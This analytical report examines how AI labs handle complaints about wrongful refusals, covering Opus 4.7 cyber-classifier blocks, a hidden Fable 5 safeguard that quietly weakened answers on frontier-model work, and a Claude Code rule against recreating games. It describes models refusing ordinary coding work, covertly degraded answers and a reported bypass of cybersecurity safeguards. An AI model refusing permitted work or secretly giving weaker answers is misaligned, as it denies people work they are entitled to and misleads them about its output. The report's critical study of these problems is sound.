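Most of this research concerns ordinary software, where the same input usually produces the same fault. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied bugs in AI agents that appear only when the model gives a particular response, which makes them closer to safety failures. They found 255 in the trackers of OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and two toolkits for building agents. None of their categories covers wrong refusals, but the difficulties are similar, since the bugs could depend on a long conversation, the state of the user's files, or the model version.

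In 108 of the 255 cases, the agent produced a plausible but wrong result without any warning. For example, a Codex user got a detailed account of browser checks that the agent had never had permission to run. Under-refusals are just as hard to notice, because a harmful answer looks like ordinary help to anyone who isn't comparing it with the policy.

Developers merged a fix to the program around the model in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In 116 they joined the discussion without settling where the fix belonged, and in 38 they never replied. The share without a reply is probably higher for trackers in general, since Chen and colleagues included only issues that had several commenters or a linked pull request. When one user proposed a way to stop Codex from overwriting his edits, an OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried it and that the problem "needs to be addressed at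 the model level". A tracker for the program is poorly suited to such reports, because the people who close issues there may not be able to fix the model, and a fix may not involve any change to the code that the tracker covers.

"Cannot reproduce" is the weakest of the usual reasons for closing a safety report. If a block occurs with probability p each time the same conversation runs, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. If a classifier blocks a harmless conversation one time in ten, an engineer who reruns it once will miss the fault 90% of the time, and needs 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. A block that occurs one time in a hundred requires 299 runs. These figures assume that the engineer has the whole conversation and the same model and filters, so even a thousand clean runs would prove little if the reporter pasted only the last message.

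The lab can also change a classifier on its servers while the user's program keeps the same version number. If the error doesn't appear when an engineer reruns the conversation a week later, the lab may have fixed it, or the engineer may just have been lucky. "Cannot reproduce" would be a fair reason to close a report if the closing comment stated what the engineer had rerun, how many times and on which model. A script inside the lab could rerun a saved conversation hundreds of times, and again after each change to the classifier.

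Duplicates are hard to recognize because a refusal leaves no crash trace. The booking site's password list and a badly worded system prompt can lead to the same complaint. Under the rule in *TianoForge*, reports of these two problems are not duplicates, but a similarity search could easily match them. Even true duplicates are worth keeping, since a second conversation with the same wrong flag gives the lab another example for retraining the classifier. Closing a duplicate would do little harm if the lab merged it into the main report and kept the request ID, but labeling it as a duplicate and linking it to the main report doesn't do that.

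Inactivity is a slightly better reason to close a report about an AI service than one about ordinary software, because a change on the server can make the problem disappear. But the reporter's silence is poor evidence that the problem is gone, since people who reword a blocked request and move on also stay silent. The lab can check by rerunning the conversation. It should close a report for inactivity only after asking the reporter for something it cannot get elsewhere, such as the request ID, and getting no answer.

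Leaving issues open for longer would not be enough, because somebody has to match each report to the logs within the first few weeks, before the logs are deleted. Anthropic normally keeps business customers' data for 30 days, and the Claude Code tracker's bot closed untouched issues after 28 days. By then, the logs that could have confirmed a report were about to be deleted, and a new issue about the same incident would have had no logs to support it.

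No lab could do this by hand for 2,000 reports a week, but most of those are about crashes, billing and missing features. The stale bot's default settings exempt any issue labeled "security", and a similar label could keep reports of suspected safety errors open until someone has checked the logs. This would work only if the triage model recognized those reports, which is difficult when the user writes only that Claude refused.

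## The Claude Opus 4.7 blocks and what complaint counts show

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic conceded the model was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from the public over safety concerns. Anthropic had announced the week before that it would test new cybersecurity safeguards on weaker models, and its release post, *Claude opus 4.7*, described Opus 4.7 as the first of them. The safeguards would block requests that looked like prohibited or high-risk security work. Anthropic expected their real-world use to help it prepare a broad release of models like Mythos.

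It needed to learn, among other things, how often the new safeguards blocked harmless work, and complaints turned out to be a poor way to measure this.

### The April complaints

More than 30 people filed reports on the Claude Code tracker that month about usage policy errors on seemingly harmless work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarizes an article in The Register. They had been writing ordinary software, modeling the structure of biological molecules, or preparing cybersecurity teaching material. Some got the error on prompts in Russian. Others had an approved exemption for security work that stopped applying when they used the API.

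The complaints on Cursor's forum were about even plainer tasks. In the main thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one user was building a web calculator. Another was writing a work scheduler for an assembly line and gave up after the filter blocked the message "hello!". In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a user asked Claude to repair wrongly encoded files in his own project. Claude found more than 160 and called them critical, but the filter blocked it as it began repairing them.

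Some of the blocks began before Opus 4.7. Ten days before the release, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had suddenly begun blocking security researchers' work on exploits, including sessions that had run without trouble days earlier. The new safeguards also affected Opus 4.6. rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* cites issue 50162, filed by someone who had permission to look for flaws under a bug bounty. His work ran on Opus 4.6 on April 15 but failed on April 17.

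Some refusals that month probably had nothing to do with a classifier. Claude Code attached a malware warning to every file that Claude read, like the one that stopped the Managed Agents user described earlier. rentierdigital points out that the warning's last sentence forbids Claude to improve the code but doesn't repeat the condition "if this is malware". Earlier models applied the condition anyway, but Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally, which Anthropic advertised as an improvement. In issue 49363, a user ran five copies of Claude in parallel on one set of changes, and three refused while two finished. rentierdigital attributes the difference to which files each copy had read, but concedes that Anthropic has not confirmed the diagnosis and that the classifier may also contribute. If the diagnosis is right, Anthropic could fix these refusals by rewriting that sentence, and retraining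 the classifier would not help.

### How one passage blocks a whole session

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so Claude Code sends the earlier conversation with each new message. If the classifier flags a passage in the tenth message, Claude Code sends it again with the eleventh, and the user can get the same error even after typing only "ok".

yurukusa (2026), in *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, collected examples from the tracker. (yurukusa is a Claude Code user who catalogs its faults and sells a monthly digest about them.) In issue 61185, one command printed a blocklist of 17,000 lines into the conversation, and that was enough. Other sessions failed more gradually. Somebody programming their own circuit boards discusses secure startup and encryption keys for an hour, and then the instruction to program the remaining boards triggers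 the block. yurukusa's explanation is that harmless security terms add up until the conversation as a whole looks suspicious. That is plausible, although nobody outside Anthropic can check it. The user then has to start a fresh session and pay for Claude to read everything again.

Long sessions also give the classifier more chances to be wrong. A coding agent may send 200 requests in an afternoon, since each file it opens or command it runs usually requires another request. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% per request and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Real errors aren't independent, because the same passage is sent again with each request, but a low per-request rate can still disrupt a noticeable share of working days.

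The filter kept blocking one Cursor user's message "Go ahead", which approved a plan that Opus 4.7 had proposed. Most people in his position would have reported that Claude refused "Go ahead", but he worked out that the cause was probably an old prompt in his project. The project checked AI analysis of surveillance footage, and the prompt used one bias to counteract another. After he added a paragraph explaining why, the block went away. He thought the filter had been right to stop him, because he had explained badly what he wanted and why.

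### The clusters in May and June

In a separate list of Claude Code's recurring faults, yurukusa counted more than 25 issues from May 18 to May 27 about mistaken policy blocks. The blocked users had typed "hi", asked Claude to read ordinary code, or written harmless prompts in Russian, Polish or Spanish. The same prompt could fail once and pass on the next attempt. By May 28, Anthropic had not commented on any of this, but the tracker's bot had linked at least three chains of duplicates. The issues had about 40 reactions in total, an average of fewer than two each. An issue needs ten thumbs-up to be exempt from going stale.

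Another wave of blocks followed in June, in Claude Code versions from about 2.1.161 to 2.1.167. In *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, yurukusa reports that the block now appeared on routine database edits, a bare status command and, again, "hi", and then persisted for the rest of the session. Yurukusa says rewording is useless because the conversations contained no security content to remove. This is hard to reconcile with yurukusa's earlier theory about accumulated vocabulary. Perhaps there were two faults, or the theory was wrong.

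The issue numbers are a better clue. The four that yurukusa cites run from 65846 to 65873. In late May, issue numbers were rising by about 290 a day, so at that pace all four were filed within a little over two hours. Four people are unlikely to have changed their habits in the same two hours. A sudden change at Anthropic's end is a better explanation, and the versions may differ only because people had different ones installed.

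### What reached Anthropic from Cursor's forum

When the blocks began, many of Cursor's customers posted the request ID, as a good reporter should. In *Request blocked by Anthropic*, a user gave the ID, the error, the model and the product, and asked "Why?" Staff replied that the decision came from Anthropic, that Cursor relayed it but could not change it, and that Opus 4.7's filter was stricter than the previous model's and scanned the whole chat and codebase. They suggested trying another model or Anthropic's verification program.

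The assembly-line developer had asked a more useful question in the main thread, which was whether he could report bugs directly to Anthropic. Staff offered him the same two options, neither of which is a way to report a bug.

Anthropic's servers had already processed each request and recorded the flag, at least where the customer's privacy settings allowed a record. A forum post adds a user's claim that the flag was wrong, but an Anthropic engineer would have trouble matching the post to the log entry. The IDs on the forum are long hexadecimal strings from Cursor's error message, while Anthropic's begin with "req_", so Cursor would have to match them.

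Cursor's staff had seen enough cases to write, in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, that there were "a lot of false positives on legit code". A company that sees blocks across thousands of projects could give Anthropic a far better sample than any of its users. In its public replies, Cursor offered only to forward a signal without details, though it may have passed on more in private.

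In a later reply in *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one user wrote that the only thing that had worked was "Don't use 4.7". In *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, from May, a user on Opus 4.6 was getting the error every few minutes and declined to "burn time or brain cells" on changing a routine that had worked before. The data he pasted contained the tag "cyber_policy_review", which identifies the filter that fired, but nobody in the thread mentioned it. He got a link to Anthropic's support page.

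### The two categories and the verification program

Before October 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sorted blocked uses into two categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or copying out data in bulk, have almost no defensive purpose, and applying to the Cyber Verification Program does not unblock them. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building attack tools, are also part of a security tester's job. Claude blocks these by default, but the program can lift the block.

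Web calculators belong in neither category, so blocking one is a mistake. The authorized tester is a harder case. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users may do security research on systems they own or have permission to test, and a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Blocking an authorized test is therefore an over-refusal under the policy, even though the classifier worked as Anthropic designed it.

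Anthropic also knowingly blocks some harmless requests. In a post about a later model, Fable 5, Anthropic described a "safety margin" of probably innocent requests that it blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A user who complains about a block within the margin is reporting a result that Anthropic has already accepted, but the user can't know that.

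On October 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers for its newest models:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems to test them, exploit development | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
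| Specialized Access | The same for critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

The two-day target replaces the seven business days Anthropic gave earlier that month. Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic had admitted on its earlier help page that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake.

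For a security team at a company, this is a reasonable remedy. It does much less for other people who ran into the blocks:

- Users on the free plan cannot apply.
- An independent tester can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, which covers the actual testing.
- Companies on Amazon Bedrock can join only if Anthropic has exempted them from its data retention rules, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of flags.
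- Customers of a product like Cursor need an enrollment link from the seller, and Anthropic noted in an earlier version of the page that this works only if the seller supports the program.
- Organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers face a more cautious review.
- A structural biologist gains nothing, because the program adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic has a separate program for life sciences organizations.

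The largest group without a remedy is people who don't do security work. The developer of the calculator has no security work to describe, and Anthropic tells applicants that everyday development doesn't require the program. Cursor's staff sent people like him to the program, although it wasn't meant for their problem. OpenAI's equivalent for Codex has a similar gap.

Approval also makes informative complaints less likely. A professional who reviews malware is well placed to identify which harmless requests the classifier misjudged, but after approval she encounters fewer blocks and has less reason to report them.

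### What a count of 30 can mean

The number of complaints depends on three things:

expected reports = requests × false-positive rate × chance that a blocked user files a report

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude Code handles 10 million requests in a month and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If users report 0.3% of those blocks, the tracker gets 30 reports. Now suppose a better classifier wrongly blocks only 0.01% of the same number of requests, or 1,000, but users report 3% of those blocks. The tracker again gets 30 reports, so the tracker alone can't show that wrong blocks fell by 90%.

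A rise is just as ambiguous, since any of the three factors can cause it. According to yurukusa, The Register found two or three policy complaints a month in mid-2025 and more than 30 in April 2026. The Register published on April 23, so the daily rate had risen at least 14-fold. But the dates in yurukusa's list show that the tracker also grew, from about 60 new issue numbers a day in early June 2025 to about 410 in early April 2026. As a share of all new issues, policy complaints rose only two- to threefold.

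That remainder could still come from the third factor, the chance that a blocked user files a complaint. Press coverage raises that chance by showing people that others have the same problem and where they are reporting it. A block that ends a whole session instead of stopping one message also raises it, while an easy switch to another model lowers it. Cursor's main thread had about 6,500 views and 28 replies by mid-May. Views include repeat visits and curious readers, so the ratio isn't a reporting rate, but it suggests that many people look up an error without replying.

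Chance matters less here. If reports arrive independently at an average of 30 a month, 19 months out of 20 will bring between about 20 and 41. A change from 30 to 38 could therefore easily be chance. A change from three to 30 is too large to be chance, but it may have a cause other than a change in the classifier.

The error rate probably did rise in April. The evidence comes from users' comparisons between models, not from the number of complaints. Several users had worked on the same project for weeks with Opus 4.6 and were blocked as soon as they switched to Opus 4.7. The user and the project stayed the same while the model and its filter changed, so a greater willingness to complain cannot explain the difference. Anthropic had also announced that it was adding blocks, and it is hard to do that without adding some mistaken ones.

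Only the lab can measure the false-positive rate. It could draw 400 flagged conversations at random and have people judge them, which would give the share of wrong flags to within about five percentage points. Some would be hard to judge because a conversation doesn't always show whether a tester has permission. The lab could then divide the estimated total of wrong flags by the number of harmless requests to get the false-positive rate.

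Anthropic evidently measures something like this. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that customers pay for some requests that a classifier stops before Claude answers, but only in the three areas where false positives are rarest: biology, the copying of Claude's reasoning, and the development of frontier language models. Cybersecurity is not among them, so as of September 2026, by Anthropic's own figures, the cyber classifier has a higher false positive rate than the classifiers for those three areas, though Anthropic has not published the rates.

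### Why harmful answers produce almost no complaints

The same arithmetic applies to under-refusal, with different terms:

expected reports = forbidden requests × share that Claude answers × chance that somebody reports the answer

Suppose that users make 10,000 forbidden requests in a month and Claude answers 10% of them. Those 1,000 harmful answers equal the number of errors the better classifier made by blocking legitimate requests. But someone who got ransomware from Claude has good reason not to report it. If one harmful answer in 100,000 leads to a report, the lab can expect 0.01 reports a month, or one in about eight years. If the classifier let through twice as many forbidden requests, the expected wait would fall to about four years, and the lab still wouldn't notice the change from reports.

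So a thousand wrongful blocks produce 30 complaints, while a thousand harmful requests that get through produce none. A lab that tuned its classifier by complaints would loosen it, see complaints fall, and conclude that it had improved the product. That might be true, but complaints would also fall if the lab had loosened the classifier far too much.

A few people do have a reason to report a harmful answer. Someone may ask an innocent question and get alarming instructions. Researchers probe models on purpose, and victims may realize that an AI wrote the message that fooled them. Anthropic's Usage Policy gives an email address for reporting harmful outputs and also points to the thumbs-down button. A scam victim can't use the button because the conversation took place in the scammer's account, and she has no way of knowing which model wrote the text message she received.

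Deliberate testing has to catch the errors that users don't complain about. On the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic disclosed that its own evaluations had found the model modestly more prone than Opus 4.6 to give overly detailed advice on using controlled substances more safely. That is roughly the kind of error that goes unreported, and the April complaints, as SC Media summarized them, were all about Claude refusing too much.

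### Reading the complaints instead of counting them

A single complaint can prove that a fault exists, regardless of how often the fault occurs. For example, some users reported that their approved exemptions failed over the API. This suggests a broken connection between two systems, and an engineer can look for it after reading one such issue, without waiting for more.

Complaints can also be used to design experiments. Russian came up in complaints in April and again in May, along with Polish and Spanish. Anthropic could translate a set of harmless prompts into each language and see whether the classifier flags the translations more often than the English originals. In *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, Cursor's staff recalled a game project that seemed to have triggered the filter with words like "explode" and "destroy". This is easy to check by replacing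 those words and rerunning the conversation.

The wording of a refusal can also show which layer acted. A classifier block produces a fixed error message. The copies of Claude that refused in issue 49363 instead wrote a polite explanation and referred to a system reminder, which suggests that the malware instruction caused the refusals.

Users' theories about the cause deserve more caution than their observations, which are usually sound. One participant in the main Cursor thread was sure that Cursor was at fault because the error came whenever the agent tried to open a file. But opening a file also adds new text for the classifier to check, so the classifier could also explain the timing. Another participant filled in the model field as "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)", which names two different models.

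yurukusa recommends sending two nearly identical messages, one that passes and one that fails, with the request IDs of both. Such a pair narrows the cause down to the difference between them, although with a classifier this erratic each message needs several tries. It also requires the reporter to publish part of a conversation, which the firmware developer with encryption keys in hers can't do. In issue 64287, a user asked Anthropic for a private channel made for false positives. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic now asks people to use "Send feedback" when their legitimate security work keeps getting flagged.

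## The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Users blocked by the Opus 4.7 filter saw an error. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that took effect without notifying users.

Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic described most of these safeguards in its launch post but disclosed one only in the system card, its report on the model's safety tests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, noted that the card was 319 pages long.

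| | Visible safeguards | Hidden safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; distillation (using Claude's answers to train another model) | Building frontier language models, including the training infrastructure and the chips |
| Response to a flagged request in Claude's apps | The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered | Fable 5 answered, but less capably |
| What the user saw | A notice that the model had switched | Nothing |
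| Anthropic's estimate of how often it acted | Under 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations |

Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes at length the original passage on the hidden safeguard, which named three methods. Anthropic could alter the text the model received, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction (a "steering vector"), or add a small set of specially trained weights. Claude would be less effective at this kind of work but otherwise behave much as usual.

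The estimates count every time a safeguard acted, rightly or wrongly. They also use different units, and a session that the hidden safeguard weakened would have counted among the 95% without a fallback. The second estimate is small, but the affected traffic was concentrated in a small share of organizations. If those organizations had sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have acted on about 30% of their requests. They probably sent more, which would lower the share.

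The visible safeguards were also much more active in some kinds of work than on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, the model fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, so the safeguards had apparently removed about two-thirds of its lead over the older model. Anthropic could explain the lower score because it could count the fallbacks. An outsider whose test set off the hidden safeguard would have recorded a low score and blamed the model.

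### What a user could have reported

Suppose a university group is training a small language model on a few machines and asks Fable 5 why the training keeps slowing down. Anthropic didn't intend to restrict work like this, but the classifier misclassifies it as a frontier project. Fable 5 suggests a few changes that don't help. The group spends a day trying them and concludes that Fable 5 is bad at distributed training.

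If anyone in the group files a report, it will be a complaint about poor answers. An engineer with the request ID could presumably find the intervention in Anthropic's logs, but the group has no reason to send the ID, and whoever triages the complaint has no reason to look for a safeguard. In the formula for expected reports, the chance that a user reports the block as a mistake is close to zero, so the number of such reports is too, however often the classifier is wrong.

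Anthropic's development work shows how easily such an intervention can be mistaken for a malfunction. Early prototypes made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning, according to the system card's discussion of model welfare. Anthropic found that the launched version did not increase the model's apparent distress, but this finding does not show whether users could recognize a mistaken intervention.

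Quality complaints were already hard to diagnose, as Anthropic had found with Claude Code that spring. A secret safeguard adds another possible cause that users can't check.

A hidden safeguard also gives users it never affected a reason to suspect it. If one answer in a hundred is poor for ordinary reasons, those answers outnumber the hidden interventions by more than 30 to one. Most users who blamed the safeguard for a bad answer would therefore have been wrong, and Anthropic would have had to separate their reports from the few that were right.

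### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that with a technical barrier it would avoid helping the companies most willing to break them.

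*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's developer account gave the argument for hiding the safeguards. According to the post, Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and safely. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic launch sooner with very few false positives.

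By this reasoning, a rival lab that sees a fallback notice knows its wording failed and can rephrase the request until one version gets through. The classifier must then be broad enough to catch the rephrased versions too, so it will stop more innocent requests. If the lab gets a plausible but weaker answer, it can't easily tell whether the classifier fired, so the classifier can be narrower and stay close to the work Anthropic wants to restrict.

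This advantage is real but limited. A well-funded lab can run the model's code, compare the result with another model's, and notice that Fable 5 does unusually badly on one subject. Anthropic had also announced the safeguard in the system card, so a rival knew to look for it. The university group was less likely to have read that far into the card.

The number of false positives also doesn't show how much harm each one does. When a visible safeguard is triggered by mistake, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and knows which model wrote it. If the safeguard is hidden, the user may build on bad advice for days, so it could make far fewer mistakes and still do more damage.

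Reviewers checking a sample of flagged conversations would have missed some mistakes, because a conversation about splitting a training run across machines may look the same whether it comes from a rival lab or a university course. The user knew which it was but had no reason to say so, because the safeguards were hidden.

### The reversal

Researchers began objecting within hours of the release, and by June 11 Anthropic had apologized, promised to make the safeguard visible, and rewritten the system card. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Starting that week, flagged requests about frontier model development would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Developers using the API would get a reason for the refusal.

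Some critics objected to more than the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that labs use AI safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows science, including medical research that depends on AI.

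A notice doesn't resolve Howard's or Neyshabur's objections, since a visible block still restricts the same work. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better, and Anthropic kept the category. A rival lab that is blocked today can object to the policy, but it has no false positive to report. The change mainly helps people like the university group, who can now see that the system has wrongly flagged them.

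The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Any increase may not have lasted. By September, frontier model development was among the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which suggests that a visible safeguard in this area could become fairly precise within three months. But this ranking only compares categories, and the main one with a higher rate is cybersecurity, where Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect many fallbacks.

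### Where to send a mistaken flag

In June, Anthropic's developer account named three reporting routes, all private: /feedback, a thumbs-down on the fallback, and the appeal form for API requests. It did not list the public issue tracker. The thumbs-down depends on the reversal, because users can't rate a fallback they aren't shown.

An advantage of reporting these errors privately is that /feedback captures the whole conversation, including text the user never typed. But other users cannot learn from a private report that a problem is widespread.

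Some people used the tracker anyway. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed issue 66657, which reported that Fable 5 in Claude Code could fall back as early as the first turn. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes the issue and calls the switch silent. If that is right, the notice Anthropic had promised was missing or easy to overlook.

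A disease modeler's files probably mention diseases, and at launch Anthropic sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier may therefore have worked as designed, even if the greeting was harmless. A public issue that quoted only the first message would not let an engineer check this.

Anthropic also reduced its dependence on users for the underlying data by requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and other models of similar ability, including traffic through outside cloud platforms. One stated purpose was to find and reduce false positives. Engineers could now check records even from business customers who had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. These records show what the classifier flagged, but often not the user's reason for requesting it.

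In its current help pages, Anthropic directs Fable users, like Opus 5 users, to "Send feedback" and says that reports of incorrect blocks help it narrow the safeguards.

### What changed in later releases

The first major change to the classifiers made them stricter. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Complaint counts for those weeks would fall sharply simply because nobody could use the model.

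Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could do the same. It considered this to be routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

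Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A single report about answers that got through led Anthropic to tighten the filter in less than three weeks. It moved this quickly largely because the government order kept it from selling the model until the dispute was settled. Anthropic also announced a team to watch the main channels around the clock for reports of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), but it made no comparable promise to people reporting mistaken blocks.

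Anthropic did not reduce fallbacks on harmless biology questions until August 7. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It also consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now rarely cause a fallback, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do.

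If the new classifier still catches what it should, the 85% drop in biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests means that at least 85% of the original filter's fallbacks in those tests were on requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. Anthropic had expected many such errors because it blocked almost all biology at launch to release the model sooner.

User reports may have contributed to the new rules, as the help page implies. In the August announcement, Anthropic thanks users only in general terms, saying it hopes they will keep sending feedback, and doesn't attribute any change to a report. The experts' role is clearer than the users'. Anthropic already knew that the filter was too broad, so thousands more complaints saying so would have taught it little.

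Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the model's adjusted safeguards as part of a release aimed at customers' concerns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

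That comparison depends on what counts as a false positive. In August, Anthropic used the term for very low-risk requests caught in its deliberate safety margin. In September, it defined false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block", and separately acknowledged that a wider cybersecurity margin would keep blocking some harmless work. Under the second definition, the false-positive rate can fall while the number of harmless requests blocked rises. Users lose an answer in either case, and they can't tell which kind of block caused it.

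According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), the general model keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programs that Anthropic had recently expanded. As with the Opus 4.7 blocks, these programs don't help a programmer whose ordinary debugging triggers the filter.

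## The Claude Code rule against recreating games

Anthropic had described Fable 5's hidden safeguard in a system card, but it did not announce the restriction it added to Claude Code in late October 2026. It added two sentences to the system prompt to stop Claude from recreating existing games. Users found the sentences within about three days, and Anthropic loosened them within another five. That is a quick fix for an over-refusal, but it is hard to tell which complaints led to it.

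### Discovery, confirmation and revision

The rule appeared around October 27, just as making games with Claude was quickly becoming popular. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) credited Claude Opus 5.5 with clear improvements in 3D modeling, music and game design. Within a few weeks, and without looking at the code, he had made four games that he enjoyed playing.

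Anthropic sent the rule from its servers through a setting called "tengu_heron_brook", so it could reach users without a program update. On October 30, a YouTuber known as Chasm posted the rule's text on X with a screenshot of a Claude Code configuration file. The post had more than 1.2 million views by that evening, according to VPNLab's *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* (2026).

One sentence allowed Claude to build original games, genre games and anything based on a user's own art and ideas. The other began "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game" and applied even if the user renamed the game or called it original. In *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*, Parreno (2026) repeated Chasm's claim that no setting turned the rule off. He connected the rule with a new self-assessment check that Anthropic had announced, which was aimed mainly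 at cyberattacks.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported that Addy Osmani, an engineer at Anthropic, had replied to Chasm's post. Judging by the posting times encoded in X's post numbers, he replied about ten hours after the original. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) reproduced the reply in full. Osmani wrote that Anthropic had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt on Opus 5.5 because using Claude to infringe intellectual property violates its usage policy. He expected original games to keep working and promised further adjustments. He also offered to take reports himself: "if Claude turns down something that's yours, send it my way."

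By November 4, Osmani had announced a revised rule in Claude Code 2.1.317. 凤凰网's *Claude Code 2.1.317放宽游戏开发限制* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest account of his post. Osmani admitted that the old limit was too broad and had blocked some projects. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* quotes him as saying that Claude Code had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". He again asked developers to report cases where Claude Code wrongly refused to work on their own games.

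| Request | Late October | Version 2.1.317 |
|---|---|---|
| An original game, with an existing game named as a reference | Claude might refuse | Claude should build it |
| A copy of an existing game | Claude was supposed to refuse | Claude refuses to copy it and offers an original game with a similar feel |
| A digital version that the game's owner commissioned | The rule contained no exception | Press accounts of the revision mention no exception |

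Developers who encountered the rule in its first days had no official record of it to consult. Anthropic (2026) publishes a detailed changelog for Claude Code, but Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, found no mention of the rule there. A changelog organized by program version is poorly suited to tracking text that Anthropic can change without releasing a new version.

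Game developers had to rely on a stranger's screenshot for the Claude Code rule, but Anthropic is more open about the system prompts for its chat apps. It publishes them along with earlier versions, and Willison used this record to compare Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. The difference that interested him most was about not reproducing song lyrics, which is also a copyright matter.

### Problems with the wording

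Some of the wrong refusals contradicted the rule itself, which allowed games in a genre. People often describe a genre by naming an existing game (the term "roguelike" comes from the game Rogue), and Claude seems to have treated such a name as a sign that the user wanted a copy.

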